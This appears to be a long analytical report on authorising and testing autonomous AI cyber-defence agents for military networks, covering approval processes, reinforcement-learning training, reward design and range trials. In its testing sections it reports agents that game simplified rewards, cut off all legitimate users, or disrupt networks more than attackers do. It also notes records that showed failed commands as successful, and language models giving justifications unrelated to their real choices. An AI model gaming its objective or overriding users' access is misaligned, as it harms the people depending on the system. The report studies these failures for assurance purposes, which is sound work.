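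In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe that the Pentagon has robust processes for performance testing, safety, cybersecurity authorisation and ethics, but that these have traditionally operated in isolation. The paper comes from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office and two research organisations that work with it, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In its example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws in an AI system but don't check whether slightly altered input data would make the model misclassify it. A safety board, meanwhile, confirms that a robot's machinery is reliable without realising that the same kind of input could make it move dangerously, so the system passes both reviews with the weakness undetected.

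They propose combining the reviews in one argument, called an assurance case. Developers would claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life, and they would have to support that claim with evidence from every review. For the agent, one intended outcome would presumably be that the planners keep their server when there is no intruder. Someone would have to write down how often the agent may get that wrong, and a different person would have to accept that limit.

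A newer instruction on military software partly addresses this problem. It took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Each military organisation must now assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability in its particular use. It must also verify before deployment that the capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep monitoring them afterwards. However, the organisation checking performance apparently also chooses the benchmark. If the Army chose the share of attacks detected, Panoptic Junction's 87 per cent might well be sufficient, and nobody would need to know its false positive rate. A benchmark for decisions would have to count wrongful isolations and weight each one by the disruption it caused.

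The same instruction requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions, and this requirement could matter more to Hermann's plan. It is about software development, and it is unclear whether it also covers a firewall rule that an agent writes during an attack. If it does, the department has already ruled out response rules that take effect "right out of the gate".

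### Where the planners' server strains the process

Suppose the agent passes all seven steps in the spring. Its authorizing official works for the organisation that defends the network, but the planning server belongs to an air operations system, which has a different authorizing official.

In the summer, engineers retrain the model on recent attacks. Under the guide, owners should define the conditions for retraining before the system goes into use. The cybersecurity team scans the new version and finds no vulnerabilities or signs of tampering. But the model's false positive rate has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. On the illustrative network with a million events a day, that means about 2,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. The agent is no easier to hack, so the team could reasonably conclude that its cybersecurity risk has not changed and that it needs no new authorisation. Yet the planners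 are now twice as likely to lose their server by mistake. The guide leaves it to the chief digital and AI office and the systems' owners to set minimum levels of performance.

A model that learns continuously, as MixMode's does, is harder still to handle, because there is no new version to assess. The guide treats the decision about when a model stops learning as a matter of operational risk and leaves it to the organisation. An agent that keeps learning adapts to new attacks, but the test results in the organisation's package gradually stop describing the agent that is running.

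To be useful at midnight, the agent needs permission to read logs, revoke certificates, block workstations and isolate servers. The guide recommends least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its work requires. An assessor can check that the agent cannot read the air plan or create new administrators. However, access controls can only allow or prevent the isolation of a server. They don't determine when the agent does it, which is what the planners care about.

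Harmless permissions can also cause harm when combined. If the agent revokes the administrator's certificate, blocks the workstation and then isolates the server, it has used three permissions as the official approved them. It may also have locked out the only person on duty who could undo the damage. An assessor who checks the permissions one at a time would miss this.

The third difficulty is that the action crosses a boundary. Under the guide, an AI system that interacts with systems outside its own boundary needs an agreement that sets out the interaction and the authorities involved. One purpose of the agreement is to stop other defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an intruder's, which could happen if the AI revoked certificates in the middle of the night. The official responsible for the planning system might let the agent read the server's logs but not isolate the server.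 Or the agreement might permit isolation except during operations, in which case someone would have to tell the agent whenever an operation began.

If the two officials cannot agree, the RMF provides a department-wide working group to resolve disputes over shared risk and a higher committee to hear appeals. This process is adequate for negotiating an agreement in advance, but it is no help when an agent encounters an unforeseen case and has a few minutes to act. The decision then becomes a matter of command authority.

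### What the CSET study found about delay and reuse

These difficulties would matter less if officials could revisit an authorisation quickly, but *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) argues that they usually cannot. Major Katherine Carroll wrote the study as a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published it in August 2026.

She searched public and internal government repositories for figures on how long an ATO takes and found no baseline for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates vary partly because programme managers count from the award of the contract, while authorising officials count from the arrival of a complete package. She therefore relied on official documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and practitioners' experience, and followed an imaginary AI drone swarm through the process. The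 resulting study is good evidence of where programmes get stuck, but weak evidence of how long the delays last. One of its few figures comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months.

According to Carroll, a programme's problems start before the Risk Management Framework (RMF) process does, because it must first find an authorizing official with the right authority and time to spare. No accessible directory exists, so programmes go "authorizing official shopping". The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, with differing procedures and paperwork. NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000 controls, of which several hundred apply to most military systems, and officials rarely publish which ones matter most to them. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff.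 Officials then accept familiar-looking paperwork in place of evidence that a system is secure.

AI makes this worse because few assessors understand both the technology and the mission. In Carroll's example, the assessor has a week or two and asks for documents that cannot exist for an AI model. Assessors who struggle to judge whether a model is secure are unlikely to be able to judge whether it would treat the administrator's midnight login correctly.

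She also argues that the incentives favour delay. Federal law emphasises preventing breaches, and nobody holds an authorizing official accountable for harm caused by delay. An autonomous defender probably strengthens this bias, because it is easier to blame an outage on the decision to approve the system than to blame an intrusion on the decision to refuse it. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's judgement about one case, but refusing or delaying approval can also do harm. Congress has since required the department to set timelines for these decisions.

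Reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it, is supposed to save time. Under the RMF instruction, authorizing officials are to promote it, and no organisation may refuse to deploy a system because of its risk if the department's top risk committee has accepted that risk on everyone's behalf. But Carroll found that officials often cannot find or open each other's packages, want different controls and formats, and gain little by cooperating. Many programmes therefore give up and start a new package.

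Reuse works better within shared computing platforms that are already authorised. Such a platform can supply more than 80 per cent of the controls required for software designed to run on it. An agent built that way would already have most of its security evidence, and only a small part of its authorisation package would concern the agent itself.

Carroll makes five recommendations:

- Organisations should publish the controls they consider critical and the responsibilities of their authorizing officials.
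- Everyone should submit evidence in a standard format that computers can read.
- Programmes should budget for AI "red teams" that attack a system continuously to find its weaknesses.
- The government should experiment with AI agents that find and share existing assessments.
- The military and intelligence agencies should presume that a system approved by one official is adequate for the others, apart from a "no list" of high-risk systems such as nuclear command and control.

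She concedes that these ideas carry risks. An agent with access to every assessment would gather the government's known weaknesses in one place, which would make it a valuable target. Staff might defer to the AI's findings or stop thinking for themselves, and the AI might be wrong. She would try the sharing agents on low-impact, unclassified systems first and never connect them to nuclear command and control. She replies to critics that today's process already has similar risks, because assessors who lack technical expertise rely on checklists.

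That is a fair defence of the proposals for ordinary software, but presumed adequacy is a poor fit for an autonomous defender. The agent's code has the same vulnerabilities wherever it runs, but the harm its mistakes cause depends on the network. With the scores used earlier, wrongly isolating the planners' server did 30 times as much harm during an operation as in peacetime, and moving the agent from an office network to an operations centre could make as large a difference. The existing guide at least requires someone to review whether the evidence fits the new use. Under Carroll's proposal, approval in one place would immediately allow all the services to field the agent, unless someone had put it on the "no list".

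Carroll describes a dispute over administrator access. Security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for threats, sometimes want this access to applications they do not fully understand. She warns that they could then accidentally cause the kind of outage they are there to prevent. An AI agent with the same access and no better knowledge of the application could cause one faster.

### Continuous authorisation

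An ordinary ATO can last up to three years, but the software it covers may change every week. Katie Arrington, who was acting as the Pentagon's chief information officer in 2025, complained that an ATO captures the software at a single moment, even though it changes with every patch. A continuous ATO is meant to solve this. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained an early one in 2018. The authorizing official approved the unit's pipeline for building, checking and releasing software, so developers could release any update that passed the pipeline's checks without seeking further approval.

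In 2024 the Pentagon published department-wide criteria for a continuous authorisation to operate (ATO). To qualify, a system's owners must monitor its security controls continuously, defend it actively and use secure development methods. Carroll points out that a continuous ATO speeds up updates but does not make the initial authorisation easier.

Companies that supply AI want a continuous authority to operate because it can let them change a tool's models without losing authorisation. VIA Science's *VIA Agentic Solution Awarded IL5 Continuous Authority to Operate* (2026) announced that the Air Force had granted one to eJARVIS, an AI data analysis tool, at a level that covers some sensitive unclassified information. The company says it has changed the tool's language models nine times since it began working with the Air Force and kept its continuous authorisation throughout.

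This may be a good trade-off for a tool that mostly answers people's questions, since users can reject a bad answer. On the planners' server, however, each of nine model changes could alter what gets treated as an intrusion. The pipeline would detect this only if its checks covered decisions as well as code. For example, it could run each new model on a fixed set of past incidents, including harmless midnight repairs, and block the release if the model isolated too many servers. Continuous authorisation allows such a check, but the general criteria do not call for one. In July 2025 the tailoring guide left the special criteria for AI systems to future work.

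### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the RMF for relying too much on static checklists and manual work, and promised automated, continuous risk management in five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Arrington had promised for months to "blow up" the RMF, and MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* described the new scheme as its replacement.

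The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* seems to be more a faster way of carrying out the RMF than a substitute for it. Its chart assigns all seven RMF steps to the Construct's five phases, so that testing corresponds to "assess" and onboarding to "authorise". About six weeks after the Construct was announced, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a Pentagon information centre's directory of policies in force, still listed the RMF instruction. Carroll thought in August 2026 that it was too early to judge the results. She expected the Construct to suit cloud software best and doubted that it would help novel AI systems in the field as much.

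In the chart's operations phase, dashboards and alerts track the risk that each system poses. When the risk is high, a watch officer at the cybersecurity service provider decides whether to disconnect the system. This is very close to the decision about the planners' server, and the Construct leaves it to a person, automating only the evidence that reaches the watch officer. The dashboards could also show how many of an agent's isolations were mistakes, if someone collected the figure, but none of the Construct's ten principles is about whether automated decisions are right.

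Newer projects also concentrate on the evidence. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets companies submit code to an Army testing pipeline before they have a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants them to receive a "green check mark" within minutes, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). The Army plans to add frontier AI models to help prioritise repairs. Authorising officials will still formally decide whether to accept risk, according to MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents that write parts of the ATO paperwork, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

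All this should help a defender whose improved agent is waiting for approval while attackers' tools get better. It may also mean that evidence about the agent's decisions lags further behind its approval. A pipeline can scan code in minutes, but on a network where real attacks are rare, it could take months of operation to learn how well a new model distinguishes intruders from administrators.

### Secure by Design in Britain

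Accreditors at Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) used to approve a system at the end of a programme. In 2023 the ministry began replacing this with Secure by Design, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Military Embraces Security by Design* described as a move to "continual risk management". The change made the people who commission, own and build a system accountable for its security, according to UKAuthority's *MoD adopts secure by design for cyber security*. Christine Maxwell, the ministry's director of cyber defence and risk, said teams had to own the risk themselves.

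One reason for the change was the way suppliers had treated accreditation. Mark Parkin of Rolls-Royce said they largely saw it as a "risk transfer exercise". Once the government had signed, much of the responsibility was the government's, and suppliers had little incentive to improve security while the accreditation lasted. The same could happen with an AI agent if its developers assumed that an ATO made someone else responsible for its behaviour.

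The central figure in the British system is the senior responsible owner, who leads a project from the outset. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's notice *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), the owner must ensure that the delivery team has a published "cyber risk appetite", a statement of how much cyber risk the capability may run. The owner must also ensure that decisions about developing and using the capability take account of the risk to the ministry's data and capabilities. Accreditation remained an option at first, since the notice let owners ensure that teams either followed the new requirements or completed accreditation.

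All new programmes must follow the UK Ministry of Defence's Secure by Design approach, and *Secure by Design* (2023) called cybersecurity "a licence to operate item" that programmes could not trade away. Teams assess their own management of risk and must review the assessment at least every three months, according to the ministry's *Secure by Design* guidance. The rules also cover suppliers' systems that handle defence data, and the required activities include testing and planning for the system's whole life, according to a summary by the consultancy Logiq. After two years the ministry reported significant progress (*Secure by Design*, 2025), though it was assessing its own programme.

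The British approach has an advantage for the agent on the planners' server, because the senior responsible owner would remain answerable after the summer retraining and could not cite an accreditor's signature from the spring. But a review every three months is slow for software that can change its behaviour overnight. The approach also creates a conflict of interest, because the person under pressure to deliver the agent on time also judges whether it is secure enough. Carroll explains that the Pentagon separates those responsibilities so that security does not give way to cost and schedule.

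The two countries are closer than this suggests. The RMF instruction recommends choosing authorizing officials from the senior leaders of the organisations that own the mission, so that they weigh the mission's needs as well as security. Neither country's process requires anyone to state how many wrongful isolations would be acceptable. The British risk appetite statement would be a natural place to set that limit. A senior responsible owner could write that the agent may wrongly isolate a server at most once a month in peacetime and never during an operation, and the delivery team would then have to show that it could meet the limit.

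## What testing can and cannot show about an autonomous defender

A delivery team that had promised at most one wrongful isolation a month could not test that promise by connecting its agent to the planners' server and counting the mistakes. The agent would disrupt the planners' work while it learned, and real intrusions are too rare to show how well it handles them. Developers therefore train and test such agents on imitation networks, where software plays the attacker and often the ordinary users as well. Some imitations can be run millions of times and others closely resemble a military network, but it is hard to build one that does both.

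### Learning to defend by trial and error

Much of the research on autonomous cyber defence uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusting its behaviour to increase its future reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of computers that have raised alerts, and picks an action from a fixed set. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent loses two points when an attacker takes over a computer, loses one for restoring a computer, and gains a tenth of a point for leaving everything alone. After many rounds, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

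Formally, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where the *r*s are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.97, harm that occurs 100 steps later counts for only about 5 per cent as much as the same harm now. That is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but less so for a spy who gets in and waits for months. Hicks and colleagues warn that training in short, separate rounds also biases agents towards short-term wins.

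An agent built on a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be able to understand a maintenance ticket that says the administrator is coming in at midnight. Developers often use reinforcement learning to refine language models too, but a pure reinforcement learning agent knows only what it has learned on its practice network. Hicks and colleagues consider this an advantage, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they designed a system. But the agent also learns anything false in the practice network.

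An agent that can give two commands to 37 computers has at most 74 possible actions, so a tester can try them all, but a language model that writes its own commands has no fixed list of actions to try. The experiments below all tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, so their scores may not apply to agents built on language models.

### Simulators, emulated networks and cyber ranges

The cheapest practice network is a simulator. It tracks which imaginary computers the attacker controls, updates that record according to rules, and runs no real software. An emulated network runs real operating systems and applications on virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software inside larger ones. A cyber range is a facility for building such networks and staging attacks on them, usually with tools that imitate users and record what happens.

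The best-known simulated tests are the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. Defence researchers from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand run them through a joint body called The Technical Cooperation Program. Anyone can enter a defending agent, and the challenges have grown more realistic. CAGE 2 has one defender and 13 computers. In CAGE 4, released in 2024, five agents defend different parts of a military network, and each receives information only about its own part. Some alerts are false alarms, and some attacks trigger no alert. The agents lose points when ordinary users cannot reach the services they need, and some parts of the network matter more during certain phases of a mission. This is a simple version of the problem military planners face, where the harm from an outage depends on when it happens.

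An agent that does well in a simulator may do badly on a real network, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, Hicks and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. One part, the virtualisation gap, is the difference between the practice network and the real one, including the behaviour of users and attackers. For instance, if nobody on the practice network does any legitimate work, an agent can learn to stop attackers by cutting off everyone.

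The modelling gap comes from simplifying network defence to fit the form that reinforcement learning requires. Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, and isolating a computer takes longer than ignoring it. Some simulators also supply what the workshop's participants called "magic" observations, such as a flag that shows whether an attacker controls a computer. A defender on a real network would have to work that out from logs. An agent trained with the flag might be excellent at choosing a response but still be useless on the planners' server, where the hard part is detecting an intruder.

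### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, examined how the scoring scheme affects what an agent learns. Britain's NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, funded the work. The researchers compared the detailed schemes used in most simulators, which penalise each compromised computer and each costly action, with much simpler ones. One simple scheme gave the agent a point when no computer was compromised, deducted a point when all were, and otherwise gave nothing. The researchers trained 25 agents for every combination of scheme and network, then tested each agent for 1,000 rounds.

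Bates and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the scoring of earlier tests. Simulators typically check the network at the end of each turn. If an attacker already holding two computers seizes a third, and the defender cleans it before the turn ends, the simulator records only two compromises, even though a real attacker might already have copied the credentials on the third. They therefore counted the largest number of computers compromised at any point in the turn.

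In Yawning Titan, a very abstract simulator with networks of 2 to 50 computers, agents trained with the simple reward scheme allowed an average of 2.0 compromised computers, compared with 6.2 for the most detailed scheme. The advantage of simple rewards mostly carried over to a version of the more realistic CAGE 2, but was much smaller. There, agents that earned a point only while the network was clean allowed an average of 1.29 compromised computers, compared with 1.41 for the standard scheme.

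Those averages do not include a result that would worry the air planners. In the CAGE 2 tests, the attacker disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per round against agents trained with the simple scheme, but 0.03 times against those trained with the standard one. In the worst 5 per cent of rounds, the simple scheme's agents also allowed more compromised computers, 3.11 against 2.02. Bates and colleagues prefer these agents because they kept most intrusions among ordinary users' computers, where an attacker has fewer privileges. That preference is sensible for many networks, but a commander who depended on one server might choose agents trained with the standard scheme.

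Agents defended the network much less well when the order of moves was unpredictable. On the 50-computer network, agents trained on the best simple scheme allowed an average of 0.9 compromised computers when the defender always replied to each attacker move. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, agents trained the same way allowed 18. Real attackers do not wait for the defender to reply, so 18 is probably the more relevant number, although it also comes from a simulator.

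A training score can also improve while the agent becomes worse at its job. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, trained some standard agents in CAGE 4 with a simplified reward that left out whether users could reach their services. The agents learned a policy that scored well on this reward. Under the challenge's own rules, however, they avoided only 5 per cent of the penalty that an undefended network suffered, while agents that acted at random avoided 23 per cent.

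### Networks that change size

Most reinforcement learning agents are also impractical for military networks because each agent fits only one exact network, and military networks change often. A standard agent has a fixed number of inputs and outputs for each computer, so if the air planners add a second server, the developers have to rebuild and retrain the agent.

Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, represented the network as a graph, with computers as points and connections as lines. Each agent condenses the graph into a summary of constant size and chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A separate rule then uses the alerts to identify that host. They tested the agents over 100 rounds of CAGE 4.

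Five of these agents, each trained for its own part of the network, avoided 58 per cent of the penalty the undefended network incurred, the same as standard agents. A single agent trained on all the parts and copied into each one avoided 69 per cent. It intervened 6 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the standard agents.

The experiment showed that one agent can defend networks of different sizes without retraining. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar networks, because the agent trained and was tested on the same five parts, although the number of active computers varied between rounds. All the work took place in a simulator. Dudman and Bull recommend next connecting the agent to an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, where it would at first only advise people.

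### A test on a Swedish cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic of the recent experiments. Researchers at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology built a network of 37 virtual machines for tracking maintenance, spare parts and salaries on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The earlier emulated-network tests that the researchers found had used fewer than ten computers.

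The agents learned in a simulator and then defended the range with no further training. They could shut a computer down or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but had no command to reconnect it. The defender incurred a penalty for each step that the attacker controlled a computer, based on how confidential and important the computer's data were. Each step that the defender kept a computer shut down also brought a penalty for lost availability, and blocking carried half that penalty. An outside party set the values. The scheme therefore measures intrusion and disruption in a common unit, as the decision rule for the planners' server requires.

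The researchers ran 134 two-hour tests, about 30 for each kind of automated defender. One reinforcement learning agent had trained on perfect alerts and another on alerts with 1 per cent false alarms and misses. They compared these agents with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in reading logs. In some tests the attacker headed straight for a payroll machine, and in others it wandered through the network. The table gives the average costs with simulated employees present, and lower costs are better.

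| Defender | Direct attack: intrusion | Direct attack: disruption | Direct attack: total | Wandering attack: intrusion | Wandering attack: disruption | Wandering attack: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
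| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attack, doing nothing was better than every automated defender. The agents stopped intrusions, but they shut down so much of the network that they did more harm than the intrusions would have. On these averages, the better agent would beat doing nothing only if intrusions counted about 3.4 times as heavily. Against the wandering attack, which reached far more computers, that agent did better than doing nothing. The people did much better than either agent against both attacks, mainly because they recognised false alarms. Only five people took part, so the size of their lead is uncertain.

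Some of what the agents learned in simulation carried over. The agent trained with false alarms beat the fixed rule against both attackers on real operating systems, where it had never practised. Removing up to three computers from the network made no significant difference to any defender, although none of the three was on the direct attacker's route. The ability to cope with ordinary work carried over much less well. With simulated employees present, the better agent's penalty against the direct attack was about 80 per cent higher than without them. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach is still far from practical because false alerts affect it so much.

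The researchers also published a candid list of what went wrong, which is useful to anyone who has to judge such a test:

- For several rounds the attack tool was not working properly, and they credited the defending agents with stopping it. They discovered the fault only because the defender that did nothing was doing suspiciously well.
- An early version of the blocking command also cut a computer's link to the monitoring system, so the agent received no more alerts from the machine it had just isolated.
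- Simulated employees switched computers back on after the agent had shut them down.
- Commands sometimes failed, but the agent's records showed that they had succeeded.

The researchers fixed some of these problems before the final tests. Only afterwards did they notice that the attacker's starting computer had no monitoring software, so the agents could not detect or remove the attacker there. A simulator would probably have hidden most of these faults, because a simulated command to isolate a computer does exactly what its programmer intended. If isolating the planners' server also stopped its monitoring, the analyst could not check whether the intruder had gone.

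### Britain's programme for testing defenders

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme was a four-year attempt to develop agents that could defend military equipment and to find out how to test them. Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the work on agents, describes the ambition as "'Full Auto' Cyber Defence" in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). It had awarded more than 100 research tasks, worth over £20 million, by the time the programme ended in March 2025. The tasks included an agent for a replica of the system that manages machinery on Royal Navy ships, early trials on a drone, and agents built on language models.

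According to *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, by the defence company QinetiQ, Frazer-Nash's suppliers built the agents and a separate part of the programme under QinetiQ evaluated them. This separation avoids the conflict of interest in Secure by Design.

The programme had practice networks at several levels of realism. Yawning Titan was the simplest. PrimAITE was a more detailed simulator, Imaginary Yak emulated networks, and PalisAIDE grew from a simple prototype into a full virtual cyber range. Developers could test ideas quickly in the simpler environments and move the best agents to the more realistic ones. The Demonstration Agent, for example, learned in PrimAITE, and QinetiQ then evaluated it in PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that transfer between the two had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

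QinetiQ developed a six-phase test process that identifies the main risks of an agent, gathers evidence about them, and repeats the cycle as the agent improves. Its central measure is a set of "mission success criteria", which record how far the network's users could still do their jobs. For the Demonstration Agent there were four mission objectives, and evaluators compared several situations:

- the network with no attack and no defender
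- the network under attack
- the network after an attack, with the agent trying to restore it
- the network with the agent running and no attack at all

The last comparison is the most valuable for the planners' server because it measures the harm an agent does when there is nothing to defend against. QinetiQ's account gives no scores, so it is evidence that evaluators can measure this harm, but not that the agent kept it low. Differences between the two practice networks affected performance in the evaluation, and the results suggested that more varied training would make agents more robust.

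QinetiQ says that moving from demonstration to use still requires "acceptance frameworks", which an armed force could use to decide whether an agent is good enough. The follow-on project has a more modest aim than "Full Auto". According to Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025), Dstl gave the company a two-year contract in July 2025 to improve awareness of network activity, in support of human users or future human-AI teams.

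### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent for the planners' server goes through a long test without a single harmful error. The number of trials limits how much confidence that should give. If the true probability of a harmful error is *f* per trial and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

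(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *f*, the solution is very close to

*f* = 3 / *n*.

Thirty clean runs on a range, about as many as each Swedish agent had, would show only that an agent fails in less than roughly 10 per cent of runs. To show that it makes fewer than one harmful error in 100,000 decisions, testers need about 300,000 trials with no such error, or about 474,000 with one.

At two hours each, 300,000 trials would take 68 years on one range, or a little over eight months on 100 copies of it. A simulator could run them quickly, but they would give a precise estimate only of how often the agent fails in the simulator. One error in 100,000 is also not a very strict standard. On the illustrative network with a million events a day, an agent that decided how to handle every event could meet it and still make nearly ten harmful errors a day.

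The senior responsible owner's limit is easier to test because it is set in errors per month. If wrongful isolations occur at a steady average rate, three months without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one a month. The team could gather this evidence in "shadow mode", where the agent reads the live server's logs but has no authority to act, and people check what it would have done. This would show how often the agent misjudges real work, but not whether the isolation command works or how an intruder would respond to it.

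Counting clean rehearsals cannot establish the other half of the limit, that no wrongful isolations occur during an operation. After 50 clean rehearsals, the failure rate could still be 6 per cent per operation, and no finite number of rehearsals would reduce that bound to zero.

Testers can reduce the testing burden by concentrating on difficult cases. Most of the million daily events are routine file transfers that no competent agent would mistake for an attack. Suppose that administrators carry out three unusual midnight repairs a month and that the agent is likely to make mistakes only on those. If it handles 300 varied rehearsals of such repairs correctly, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 per cent, which would mean less than one wrongful isolation every 33 months on average. This is far more efficient than waiting for errors to occur in operation, but it depends on testers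 knowing which cases are difficult.

The calculation also assumes that the agent will face the same mix of situations in use as in the test, an assumption that can fail in three common ways.

**The opponent adapts.** An attacker who finds a weakness that appears once in 100,000 random events can exploit it repeatedly, and the failure rate for those attacks will be close to 100 per cent. In the Swedish tests, the attacker's strategy affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied, but they tested only two strategies, and neither learned from the defender.

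The network changes after testing. For example, an update to the planning software might start copying the credentials file every night for a legitimate backup. None of the 300,000 trials would have included that behaviour. Testers could add trials of it afterwards, but only if someone told them about the update.

Retraining produces a different model, so the count of trials strictly starts again from zero. In simulator experiments, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents on the best simple scheme for the 50-computer network with random timing. The best agent allowed an average of 0.94 compromised computers, while the average across all 25 was 18, even though only chance differed between the training runs. A team that tests an excellent agent and then retrains it by the same method may therefore get a poor one. If the team retrains more often than every three months, it will never accumulate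 the three clean months that the senior responsible owner's limit requires.

Evidence from earlier trials can remain useful after a small change to the defender. If engineers correct one response rule and can show that the correction affects nothing else, most of those trials still provide some evidence about the new version. But the trial statistics do not establish that the change was small, so someone has to argue that separately.

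### An assurance case for the planners' server

The assurance case that Kapusta and colleagues propose would set out that argument, linking a claim about the agent to the evidence for it. The main claim might be:

*In peacetime, this version of the agent may isolate the planning server without approval, because it will do so wrongly less than once a month, and the planners will then have the server back within ten minutes.*

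The claim is deliberately restricted to one server, one version and one action. It excludes operations, for which the test could not establish the required limit. It holds only if several smaller claims are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can distinguish credential theft from a midnight repair. | 300 clean rehearsals on a range and three clean months in shadow mode | A kind of legitimate work that nobody rehearsed |
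| The agent stops isolating the server when an operation begins. | Tests of its link to the operations schedule, including a late or broken link | Planners start early and nobody updates the schedule |
| An analyst can reconnect the server within ten minutes. | Timed night drills on a copy of the server, with the agent switched off | Isolation also blocks the command to reconnect |
| Acting at once does more good than waiting for the analyst. | Staged attacks that compare the agent with an analyst and with no defender | Real intruders are quieter than the staged ones |
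| The evidence still describes the agent and the network. | A record of both, and a list of changes that require new tests | Someone retrains the model or updates the server without recording it |

The first two claims limit how often the agent wrongly isolates the server, and the drills limit how long each mistake lasts. Without the fourth claim, an agent that never did anything would pass, and in Sweden doing nothing worked surprisingly well compared with the alternatives. The last claim allows an official to rely in the autumn on tests from the spring. A complete case would also need evidence that an enemy could not steer the agent.

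Unlike a single test score, this lets a reader find the weak point. An official might accept the rehearsals and the drills but ask who updates the operations schedule at four in the morning. The official could get that answer from the planners' commander, but probably not from the cybersecurity assessor.

An assurance case can still be wrong. Its writers usually want approval and may not look hard for legitimate work that the rehearsals left out. The table's last column only helps if someone with no stake in the project fills it in, which is a good reason to involve independent evaluators, as ARCD did. If three clean months are poor evidence about a clever attacker, putting them in a well-organised argument doesn't make them better evidence.

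### What explanations of the agent's choices add

SecurityWeek reports that "reliable and explainable AI" is the first of six capabilities that Britain's NCSC wants for Cyber Shield, its plan for a national cyber defence that uses AI agents. An agent can have either of these qualities without the other.

During testing, an explanation can show that an agent is right for a bad reason. Suppose it correctly isolates the server in every staged attack, but an analysis shows that it relies mainly on the name of the attacking workstation, which the builders of the test range never changed. Its perfect score would then not show that it could recognise a real attack. Nyberg and colleagues tried this kind of check by training a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate one of their agents. Their simple tree could not fully represent how the agent dealt with networks of different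 sizes, so they could observe what it did but not say exactly what rule it had learned.

While the agent is in use, a good explanation gives the analyst something to check. An analyst who sees only "Attack probability 92 per cent" may simply agree, but one who sees "Unfamiliar workstation, credentials file copied, no repair scheduled" can telephone the administrator, who may have forgotten to schedule the repair. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023), which summarises ARCD's early research on the subject, adds that explanations should show users where the agent's confidence is low. The research also found that analysts need different explanations during an incident and afterwards.

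A system can explain its conclusions clearly and still perform poorly, as happened in one project that Revell describes. Its developers combined a neural network with logical rules and built an interface that let users question individual conclusions. The interface was clear and easy to use, but the system was poor at identifying malicious insiders, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of innocent colleagues. Revell therefore advises evaluators to judge an agent's performance separately from the quality of its explanations. This is especially important for language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any action, whether or not it reflects how they chose it.

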